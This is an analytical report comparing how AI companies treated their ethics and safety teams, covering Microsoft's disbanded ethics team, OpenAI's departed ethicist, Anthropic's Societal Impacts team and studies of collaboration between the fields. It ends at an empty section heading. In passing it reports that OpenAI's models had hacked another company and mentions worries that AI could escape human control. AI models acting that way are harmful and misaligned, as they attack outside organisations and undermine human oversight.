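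Google's leaders also faced outside pressure to sign that no internal proposal could have removed. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop using its products. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away. Perhaps, but a review body without a veto could not have forced Google to do so. Anthropic's refusal doesn't prove that its staff had more authority, since its executives may have agreed with them.

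Hassabis and Turner disagree about whether formal authority would help. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind that Turner quotes, Hassabis describes failing to negotiate a more independent structure for the lab within Google. He came to believe that "safety isn't about governance structures", because a board would probably make the wrong choice in a crisis and rules written years ahead would set the wrong limits. He decided to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he would be present to help decide safety questions when they came up.

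Turner replies that a person with a say in decisions faces the same pressures as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He points to the Pentagon contract, which contained no binding restrictions even though Hassabis was in that position. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were already close to the worst he could have imagined.

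This kind of trust also belongs to a person, not a team. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team depended on Ilya Sutskever to argue for its compute, and he lost his influence after voting to fire Sam Altman. At Google, Dean left to start a company in August 2026, and Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Turner had taken his proposal to both men because of their positions, and both had left those positions within five months of his lunch in Mountain View.

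## Why did companies scatter their ethics teams, and was the work kept up?

Microsoft broke up its ethics and society team because its leaders wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to a recording of an executive explaining the decision to employees. No other company's reasons are as well documented. Microsoft kept up a good deal of ethics work, and by 2026 it was reviewing thousands of AI products and features a year, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone still does what the old team did. OpenAI had, by one account, a single dedicated ethicist, and did not replace her when she left in July 2026.

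### The end of Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team was at its largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and other staff, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, but product staff often couldn't see how those rules applied to what they were building. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do. By 2022 it was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to use OpenAI's technology across its products.

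That October, a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told members that he was moving much of the team to other parts of the organisation because Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on the company to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. One employee asked him "to please reconsider this decision", saying that the team had always worried about the company's harmful effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered. He said the pressures had not changed and that the employee didn't have his view of them.

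Montgomery also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into individual product teams. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with him that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said fewer than ten people lost their jobs and that some former members had joined the company's other responsible AI groups, according to a Washington Post article that Prasashan republished. The claim that Microsoft laid off the whole team is therefore accurate, but only because the earlier reorganisation had left so few people in it.

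The October cut came a month before ChatGPT appeared, so Microsoft's leaders were not reacting to its success. Saving money doesn't explain much either. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the 30-person team would have cost $9 million a year, less than 0.5% of that. Saving money more plausibly explains the March layoffs, which were part of a cut of 10,000 jobs.

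Montgomery may mainly have wanted more people working directly on products. Avoiding delays could have been worth far more than the team's salaries, but in the remarks Platformer published, he didn't accuse the team of delaying anything, and members said they had generally tried to support product development.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022, in one of its last projects, the team tested Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that made pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E system. When researchers typed an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, the tool produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team wrote a memo warning that this could harm artists and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace to sell the work of artists whose names users searched for.

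Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. The company may have made smaller changes than the team wanted. We can't judge how much the changes helped, because neither side described them in the article.

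The team had presented the problem as a business risk, the kind of argument that the ethics workers interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* found most persuasive, but the company apparently didn't adopt its main recommendations. The risk was real. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, in a case that raised similar concerns about artists' work.

### What Microsoft kept

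Microsoft pointed out that it still had its Office of Responsible AI. A spokesperson told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the company had expanded the office and, over six years, increased the number of people in product teams dedicated to its AI principles. Shaw spoke of "hundreds of people". Platformer counted three remaining groups working on AI risks, but Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft no longer had a central team of ethicists dedicated to researching potential harms. Microsoft could have been spending more on responsible AI overall while abandoning this kind of research.

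Three years later, Microsoft was still doing ethics work. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a central office supported by "champions" in the product groups. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. A separate programme handled more than 450 sensitive cases, such as systems that could affect someone's access to healthcare, or roughly a quarter of the about 1,900 cases it had processed since 2019. Microsoft also has a new policy meant to stop users becoming emotionally entangled with chatbots, a typical subject for ethics staff.

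These figures, like those Google gave for RESIN, are counts of reviews and don't include how many products Microsoft changed or held back. Much of this work also happens just before release, whereas the old team helped designers while they were still designing a product. The closest successor may be the Emerging Technologies programme, which the Office of Responsible AI started in 2025 to give early guidance to teams building new kinds of AI. If so, some of the old team's work resumed after about two years.

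Kevin Scott, one of the two executives Montgomery had said were demanding speed, co-leads Microsoft's Responsible AI Council with the company's president, Brad Smith. His role gives responsible AI staff access to someone who can slow a launch, though he also has strong reasons not to.

### OpenAI's only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 after six years at Meta, where she led the AI ethics programmes and worked their principles into Instagram and Facebook. She left in July 2026 without a public announcement, and declined to comment when the Financial Times reported her departure the following month. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but OpenAI did not dispute it in its printed reply. A spokesperson said that "AI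 ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams considered ethics as they built models.

Bakalar had recently made a similar point, telling a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never have just "one person who serves as the moral centre". But her own job was to lead this work, and she was objecting to relying on her alone. If the anonymous source is right, nobody had that job under the arrangement OpenAI was defending.

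How much OpenAI lost is unclear. One person can't examine everything a company of that size builds, and no report describes a decision she changed. Other staff may cover some of her subjects. For example, OpenAI has advertised a safety research job that includes the effects of treating AI as human, which overlaps with her work on how people interact with AI.

OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff at about the same time, for a similar reason. According to Free Press Journal (2026), the company said safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen internal security. People worried about severe risks could evidently still affect the company's plans, but its models had just hacked another company, so executives would have been under pressure to act anyway. There is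 no comparable public example of OpenAI slowing a model's development because of an ethical concern about its users.

### Should ethicists sit together or with engineers?

Moving ethicists into product teams can give them influence earlier. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because the product team could still change direction. More often, teams consulted them after training a model, when any serious objection threatened the launch date. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk laid her off, thought closer integration could have benefits if companies were serious about it.

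However, working close to the engineers doesn't give an ethicist authority. One scientist interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* described joining a major project three months before launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." An embedded ethicist may also report to the manager responsible for the launch, so recommending a delay could hurt her performance review.

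A central team can give an ethics worker a manager who doesn't depend on a product launch, but this only helps if someone senior backs the team. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support the team when it got in the way of a product. Central teams are also easy to close, as Microsoft's was. An executive would have a harder time identifying and removing 30 ethicists spread across 30 product teams.

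The strongest practical argument for a central team is shared tools. One product manager's team ran a measurement service for the whole company so that each product team didn't have to build its own. Suppose ten product teams need the same test for bias. If an ethicist in each team spends two months developing it, the company uses 20 months of work. A central team could develop it once with two months of work, and each product team could adapt it in two weeks, which is about seven months in total. The product teams' ethicists would still be useful because they would know which parts of the test didn't suit their product.

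Companies run into trouble when they make everyone responsible for ethics without putting anyone in charge of it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said each product team had its own standards and that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

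When Twitch, the streaming service owned by Amazon, cut its ethical AI team in March 2023, it made all teams working on AI products accountable for bias, according to a Financial Times article republished by Creatori di Futuro. But a former member of the team told the Washington Post that Twitch had also reassigned people who had worked on the problem part-time. If that is right, Twitch made more teams responsible for bias while leaving fewer people to work on it. At Snap, a former employee said, the loss of one of the few people working full-time on fairness derailed a new working group on the subject.

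Embedded ethics specialists and a central team work best together. The practitioners Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted specialists in product groups, as well as internal review boards and a way to take concerns to management. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft's embedded ethics work was probably not stable in the long term without "the extra team that was in the center". Microsoft's 2026 structure has both a central office and embedded champions, which gives her view some support, although the company had kept the office all along.

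### What would show that the work survived?

The simplest way to check whether the work was kept up would be to track how much time the reassigned staff still spent on ethics. Suppose Microsoft had moved 20 ethicists into product teams in October 2022. If 16 of them still spent half their time on ethics a year later, the company would have kept the equivalent of eight full-time ethicists. If only four did, it would have kept the equivalent of two. In both cases the company could truthfully say it had moved all 20 into product teams. The same check would work for the ethics staff whom Meta and Google moved.

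A company would also need to show that the work still affected products. It could sample launches from before and after a reorganisation and record when someone first raised a possible harm, what they recommended, who decided, and what changed. The Bing Image Creator memo would supply the first two items, but Microsoft has published too little to fill in the other two. The comparison would have to allow for harder problems in newer products, since more warnings could simply mean riskier products.

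Academic research can't answer the question yet. Only three of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, a method in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Interviews are less useful here, because an ethicist who has changed teams may not know what happened to her old projects. Deng and colleagues call for more studies that follow responsible AI work over time, which are needed to answer this question.

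### Why might companies favour safety work?

Executives have not always favoured safety staff. OpenAI, for example, gave its Superalignment team too little compute. A good explanation of why companies scattered their ethics teams should account for this as well as for the safety teams that grew.

A team's usefulness to the product explains fairly well which teams companies kept. Alignment work makes a chatbot worth paying for, so Google DeepMind has a commercial reason to put alignment researchers alongside Gemini's developers. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling future systems and had little to offer ChatGPT in 2024. But usefulness doesn't explain why companies pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, which can delay a release. It also doesn't explain why Twitter's ethics team lost all but one of its 18 members even though it had fixed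 the biased photo-cropping tool.

Technical prestige may have helped safety staff, since companies tend to reward difficult engineering. This would fit what happened at Anthropic, where the advertised pay gap between societal-impacts and alignment research jobs closed at about the time the company asked for more technical skill in the societal-impacts job. But OpenAI's Superalignment team was highly prestigious, with the company's chief scientist as one of its leaders, and still couldn't get enough chips. Prestige probably affects a researcher's salary more than it affects whether a team survives.

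Founders' beliefs are a better explanation at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than at the older companies. A founder who thinks AI could escape human control probably won't wait for customers to ask before hiring people to prevent it. Such beliefs also help explain why OpenAI announced Superalignment, but not why it closed the team ten months later under the same chief executive. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the danger and still given ChatGPT priority. Microsoft's and Meta's founders did not start those companies to build AI, and we don't have figures showing that either company favoured safety staff.

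Government attention since 2023 has given companies another reason to pay for safety tests. Microsoft now has agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain that let outside specialists test its models, and it revised its framework for severe risks in early 2026 partly to match new regulations. But this attention began after autumn 2022, when Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team and Microsoft cut its ethics team. Governments also regulate the subjects ethics staff work on. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it rewrote its internal AI standard, and is preparing for rules on healthcare, policing and biometric identification. Regulation therefore probably helps both safety and ethics staff when a company needs their work for compliance.

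Platformer pointed out that an ethics team can also create legal trouble for a company if documents spelling out risks come out in a lawsuit. An artist suing Microsoft could use the memo on Bing Image Creator to argue that the company had known about the problem before launch. Fear of public criticism could also explain Google's attempt to stop Timnit Gebru's paper. But a memo warning that a model could help terrorists would look at least as bad in court, and companies publish some of their tests for such risks. They may mind those warnings less because they also make a model sound powerful, which warnings about copying artists don't. There is no public evidence that Microsoft closed its team for legal reasons.

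Pressure to release products quickly, the cause Montgomery gave, has the most direct evidence. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues that this pressure weakened ethics oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft even where that oversight still formally existed. The study relies on company documents, public statements and reports, and all four companies faced intense competition, so it can't show what would have happened without that competition. Safety staff also faced pressure, which doesn't by itself explain why some groups withstood it better than others.

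### Power from handling uncertainty

One answer comes from *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), in which Hickson, Hinings and colleagues proposed that a department gains power when it deals with uncertainty that affects other departments, is hard to replace, and does work the others depend on. If a brewery's bottling machines break down unpredictably, only its engineers can repair them, and nobody can ship beer until they do, the engineers will get their way more often than their official rank would suggest. They would lose much of that power if the brewery bought reliable machines or could easily hire outside mechanics.

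In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalled that the idea grew out of Michel Crozier's work in France. The researchers tested it in small breweries and then in packaging factories, where the departments were similar enough to compare, and Hickson thought the results were clear. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990), Saunders later surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version.

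Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer reached a similar view in a 1974 study of a university, where departments that brought in more outside research money tended to have more power. They later argued in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that this sort of power can help an organisation face reality, while formal authority and central control can shield it from outside changes. On this view, a department that became powerful by solving an old problem may keep its position after the problem has gone.

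Microsoft is the best comparison because it had two ethics groups at the same time and closed only one. The Office of Responsible AI dealt with uncertainty about rules and sensitive uses, and product teams needed its reviews. The ethics and society team helped designers foresee harm, but they could launch a product without it. The theory would predict that the office was more likely to survive. The theory also fits Superalignment, which worked on an uncertain problem and had members who were hard to replace, but no current product depended on its results. Bakalar's work on machine consciousness was probably in the same position.

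The theory fits Google less well. Google decided to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind even though the team tested models for weapons risks, a hard problem that can affect a release. The theory also concerns departments, not individuals, so it misses how much Superalignment depended on Ilya Sutskever's personal influence. And it is easy to apply in hindsight, by assuming that whichever team did well must have handled the important uncertainty.

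A fairer test would be to make the prediction in advance. For example, if a new law required companies to complete an ethics review before releasing a chatbot for children, the staff qualified to do the review should gain money and access to executives, even if the executives valued ethics no more than before. If companies gave the reviews to their lawyers instead, the ethics staff would have proved easy to replace.

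## Did unequal standing harm cooperation and breed resentment?

There is little public evidence that safety and ethics staff at the same company resented each other. Researchers in the wider fields of AI safety and AI ethics have quarrelled, and they rarely write papers together. But when company employees complained in public about money, access or the fate of their team, they nearly always blamed executives. Members of a very small ethics team at Anthropic described working closely with safety colleagues.

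### What the two groups said about each other

In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a Vox article published three months before ChatGPT's release, Piper (2022) described each group's complaint about the other. Ethics researchers thought that alignment researchers ignored real problems in favour of future ones that might never arise. Many alignment researchers thought that ethics work at the leading AI companies was mostly public relations that spared the companies embarrassment without changing the course of AI development. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, Piper called them "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other."

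The complaint about public relations was aimed at employers at least as much as at ethics staff. People on the ethics side had made the same complaint when they accused companies of "ethics washing", so the two camps could agree that the companies were not listening even if they disliked each other. Piper also cited surveys in which most ethics experts said they did not expect leading companies to start putting moral and social concerns first.

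Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI, sided with the ethics researchers on one point, writing that some people who work on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems" of AI. The criticism is more credible because Clark works at a company known for safety research. But in the words Piper quoted, he was describing people in a field and didn't mention how colleagues at Anthropic or OpenAI treated each other.

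The closest example of a quarrel within one company involved three people who had already left Google. Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, resigned in spring 2023 to warn that AI could take over. When CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru's criticism of language models, he said that her and her colleagues' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own, according to West Hawaii Today (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed soon after Gebru, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position there.

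Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google before leaving in 2019, criticised Geoffrey Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. When colleagues were taking risks to oppose the company, she said, "I didn't see any solidarity or any action" from him. She also said that the public listened once a famous man raised concerns, although women, particularly Black women and other women of color, had been the first to raise well-grounded ones.

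This resentment was about standing rather than team budgets, since Hinton was an eminent researcher and not a member of a safety team competing with Mitchell's for money. Mitchell and Whittaker were angry that Hinton, whom Google would have found hard to punish, had not defended people it could punish easily. They might have felt the same about any senior colleague who kept quiet, although Hinton's dismissal of Gebru's concerns clearly made them angrier.

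Some safety researchers also noticed the silence. *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety*, a post on a forum popular in the field, complained that nobody else there had written about Gebru's firing. This is one writer's impression, but it suggests how indifference could cause offence without anyone saying anything hostile.

It is hard to find statements by current safety or ethics employees about the other group at their company. This doesn't prove that the two groups got on well, because most people are reluctant to criticise people they work with, even without a non-disclosure agreement.

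In the wider field, researchers have argued openly about which group gets more attention. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, by then larger than that of ethics. Silva argues that money and political influence helped safety overshadow ethics, and that harm to Black people fell outside the definition of safety as a result. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race. The figures support the claim that safety research has grown faster, but many of the papers come from universities, so the figures are a poor guide to what happened inside Google or Microsoft.

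### How often do they write papers together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured collaboration between the two fields. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove matching papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609, or 9.5%, matched both.

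The researchers then found that, among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. The two groups were of similar size, so random pairing would have produced about 51%. Authors evidently prefer to work with people in their own field, or at least find it easier.

However, 51% of these authors had used both safety and ethics terms in their work, and the headline figure of 83.1% doesn't seem to count them separately. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. At those rates, for every 100 collaborations between the groups there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591, or 83.1%, were within a group. The calculation matches the headline figure only if there was no third group for mixed authors.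 Roytburg and Miller must have either left those authors out or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice would make the fields look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links separating one author from another. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The gap is statistically significant but not very large.

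They describe the connections between AI safety and AI ethics as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But when the field labels were shuffled among authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, and would exist even if safety and ethics researchers got on perfectly.

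We can't learn much about workplaces from this study, because it sorts authors by the terms in their papers and not by employer. If a safety tester and an ethics specialist at Google examined the same unreleased model every week without publishing anything, the study would miss their work. It would also count a paper by a Google researcher and a university professor who had met only twice.

### Confrontation, silence and cooperation in print

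In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers deal with each other's field. They gathered 1,775 papers from the main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including unpublished ones from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Kasirzadeh works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' ideas together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four possible combinations of high and low scores.

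| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation: tries to discredit the other field | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Bridging: faces disagreements and looks for joint work | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate coexistence: acknowledges both fields' concerns but keeps them apart | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Disengagement: does not take up the other field's arguments | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |

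Open hostility was rare. Of more than 3,500 papers, 32 were confrontational, 26 from ethics and six from safety. Nearly twice as many, 59, were attempts to bridge the fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. Someone who writes about a better way to measure bias in lending has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Most of the 95% in this category are probably specialists writing about their own subject.

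The scoring of the rarer papers is also uncertain. The researchers rated 272 papers themselves, and their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The changes may have been justified, but the revised ratings were no longer independent of the model's.

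A researcher can harshly criticize another field in a paper and still cooperate with colleagues who work in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that studying the divide between communities and institutions would require fieldwork, which they did not do. They also acknowledge that private funding and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation, which their method could not test.

### Joint work inside Google DeepMind and Anthropic

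*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long report that Google DeepMind published in April 2024, is an example of joint work by safety and ethics researchers. Iason Gabriel, the political philosopher whose work on flattery influenced Gemini, led a group of more than 50 authors, including specialists in the social effects of AI and the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton. The report covers safety and value alignment as well as privacy, misinformation and unequal access to technology.

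Alignment researchers were therefore willing to put their names to a project that an ethicist led. But different authors wrote different chapters, and people can contribute to the same volume without changing one another's minds, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call separate coexistence. The subject probably helped, because an assistant that acts on someone's behalf raises the question of whose wishes it should follow, which both fields had studied for years. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, papers that engaged closely with the other field were about three times as likely as disengaged papers to deal with moral reasoning or with teaching AI what people value.

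More is known about daily working life at Anthropic. For *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field (2025) interviewed members of its Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use the Claude models and how AI affects them. The team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Anthropic employed other ethics staff, such as those who write policies on users' wellbeing, but Societal Impacts was its main ethics research group. Anthropic's safety team was at least three or four times as large, if Rohin Shah was right that it was larger than Google DeepMind's.

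Members of Societal Impacts did not describe hostility from safety colleagues. Esin Durmus called it "one of the most collaborative teams" at Anthropic and said it worked especially closely with the safeguards, alignment and policy teams. In late 2024 it helped the safety team find out how people might use Claude to interfere with elections. Societal Impacts built the system for running the tests and analysed the results from time to time, and the safety team used the results to set its priorities.

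The team also gave safety staff a tool they needed, called Clio. It groups conversations with Claude by topic, so employees can see what people use the model for while protecting users' privacy. Two members used it with the safeguards team to look for misuse and found a network of automated accounts producing spam that Anthropic's filters had missed. They reported the failure publicly, and Anthropic made Clio an important part of its safety monitoring. A small team can apparently still be valuable to its colleagues, which would fit Hickson's theory that departments gain influence by handling other departments' uncertainty.

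Its small size still limited what it could do. Most members told Field they had more ideas than time or resources to pursue. One, Alex Tamkin, described trying to talk to 12 people, fix 20 errors and still get enough sleep before releasing a report. Joint work takes meetings and shared data as well as goodwill, so a staff shortage can reduce cooperation even without resentment.

The team had good but patchy access to leaders. Its founder, Deep Ganguli, met Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, every month, but did not speak regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. Ganguli said he had never felt unsupported by the leadership in four years, but many team members wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its models and products.

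These accounts deserve some caution. Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit and did not let her see where the team worked. An employee is unlikely to complain about the alignment team in front of public relations staff. But members did admit they were short of resources, and they gave specific examples of joint work that Anthropic had little reason to invent.

Around the time Field's article appeared, Tamkin moved to the alignment team to work on new ways of understanding Anthropic's AI systems and making them safer for users. The move shows that changing teams was easy enough, at least for a technical researcher, but one person's transfer isn't enough to tell whether alignment also offered better prospects.

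Anthropic introduced the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. Anthropic said the institute would combine and expand Societal Impacts, the Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous models could become. Clark, who in 2022 had criticised people who overlooked present harms, would lead it.

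The change put an ethics team and a safety team under the same co-founder, which should make joint projects easier. It also gave Societal Impacts a senior sponsor, whose new title was Head of Public Benefit. But the alignment team was not one of the three teams Anthropic moved, and the institute's stated purpose was to tell the outside world what the company was learning. A team could get more publicity this way but have less contact with the people training the models.

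Anthropic has tried to avoid that. Zoë Hitzig, who came from OpenAI, was one of the institute's first recruits and was hired to connect the institute's economic research with model training. Anthropic now says the Societal Impacts team turns its findings into new tests and changes to Claude's behaviour, as its members had wanted in 2025. There is no public figure for the team's size since it joined the institute, so we don't know how much of the promised expansion it received.

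### Whom did the staff blame?

Psychologists and sociologists use the term relative deprivation for the feeling that one gets less than a comparable person or group and deserves better. The idea became well known through research on American soldiers in the Second World War, which Samuel Stouffer and colleagues published in 1949. Military policemen had poor chances of promotion, yet they were happier with the promotion system than men in the Air Corps, whose chances were much better. The usual explanation is that soldiers compared themselves with others in their own branch, so an airman who stayed a private felt worse off than a military policeman who did, because more of his friends had been promoted.

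The same could happen with budgets. Suppose an ethics team and a safety team each have $10 million a year, and the company raises the ethics team's budget to $12 million and the safety team's to $30 million. The ethics team has 20% more money, but its share of the combined budget has fallen from 50% to 29%. Its members might be angrier than if the company had cut both teams to $9 million.

The theory predicts resentment only where people have someone to compare themselves with and think the difference is unfair. Twitter had no safety team whose budget its ethics staff could envy. Resentment should be more likely at Google, where both groups worked for years, and it should have grown as the safety teams did. The greater share of confrontational papers among ethics researchers seems to support the theory, since their field was losing ground, but they might have written those papers anyway because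 criticising powerful institutions is a large part of their work.

People can resent having less than another group without blaming that group. An ethics researcher may wish she had a safety colleague's budget but be angry only with the vice president who set it. So evidence that staff blamed executives doesn't rule out relative deprivation, though it makes a feud between the teams less likely.

Most of the blame went to company management rather than to rival groups. Former members of Google's ethics team complained about executives' power and the approval process for research papers. When Tech Brew (2022) asked Google whether it had changed that process, the company declined to say. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) shortly after she lost her job, Gebru gave advice to people who wanted to hold technology companies accountable. At Microsoft, an employee pleaded with the executive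 who was breaking up the ethics team.

Safety staff also directed their anger at their companies. Jan Leike's complaint about compute concerned OpenAI's priorities, and the people who asked to leave Google's responsibility team before its move were trying to escape a management decision. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers discussing competition between developers mostly agreed that it undermines precautions, whether or not the papers were hostile to the other field.

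Staff often compared themselves with product teams. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe responsible AI work as a low priority relative to building and releasing AI systems. The comparison is natural for both safety and ethics staff, because product teams are much larger and set the deadlines. At OpenAI, a safety researcher waiting for chips had more reason to envy the people working on ChatGPT than to envy the company's only ethicist.

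Still, this record probably understates any ill feeling between the groups. Executives control budgets, so blaming them is usually accurate, and it makes a better public case than admitting envy of a colleague. Reporters are also more interested in disputes with the company. Private messages might show more petty rivalry than interviews and resignation letters do.

A shared opponent can also bring people together. Alex Turner's campaign against Google's Pentagon contract was about surveillance and weapons, which ethics staff had worried about for years. We don't know how many of his petition's signers were ethics staff, but the campaign is strong evidence against the idea that safety researchers cared only about distant risks.

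### Would equal budgets have ended the quarrel?

Safety and ethics staff might have disagreed however much money each group had. Piper's article is good evidence for this, because in August 2022 she found alignment teams at fewer AI laboratories than ethics teams. The dislike she described therefore came before most of the growth in safety teams and the worst of the cuts to ethics teams. People were already in conflict over principles in February 2021, when Marian Croak took over Google's ethics researchers. She said that arguments over definitions of fairness and safety could be "polarizing at times" and asked for a more diplomatic conversation, according to Fortune (2021). She was describing disagreement among people who worked on ethical AI, which didn't depend on the presence of a richer safety team.

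Safety and ethics researchers also accept different kinds of evidence. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and only 11% mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A safety researcher may want a test she can run overnight on every new model, while an ethics researcher may think the test is worthless until someone has talked to the people the model affects. Even with identical budgets, they could find it hard to design a study together.

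Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Deng and colleagues found the same difficulty inside companies, where people trained in ethics, law or design struggled to turn principles into instructions for technical teams, and engineers struggled to explain fairness test results to anyone else. More money could pay for training or for someone to translate between the two groups, but it would not solve the problem quickly.

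Differences in belief are hard to separate from differences in resources, however, because one of the main disagreements is about resources. Many ethics researchers argue that concern about human extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. When an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models in March 2023, some of them objected that it focused on speculative risks. The argument about diverted resources would be much weaker if there were plenty of money and attention for both kinds of work. A safety researcher who thinks extinction is likely would still disagree with an ethics researcher about priorities, but would have less reason to want the ethics researcher's resources.

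Differences in belief and method probably started the quarrel, and competition for resources made it worse. Anthropic's experience fits this, since the two groups there seem to have cooperated despite a large difference in size. Members of Societal Impacts shared much of their safety colleagues' outlook. Durmus described her purpose as "building safe AI that can benefit everyone", and several members wrote code and analysed data much as a safety researcher would. Anthropic increasingly prefers technical candidates, which makes it easier for an ethics team to work with alignment researchers but may leave the company with fewer people who would tell those researchers they are asking the wrong question.

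## Did unequal treatment drive people to leave?

Poor treatment drove some people out, but none of the best-known people who left seems to have said publicly that they quit because the other group had more status or resources. Companies fired or laid off many ethics staff. Others left because they felt responsible for a product's harms but had no authority to prevent them. Safety staff more often resigned. Jan Leike complained about access to compute when he left OpenAI, but others blamed limits on publishing, the closure of their team or the company's direction.

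### Who was pushed and who resigned?

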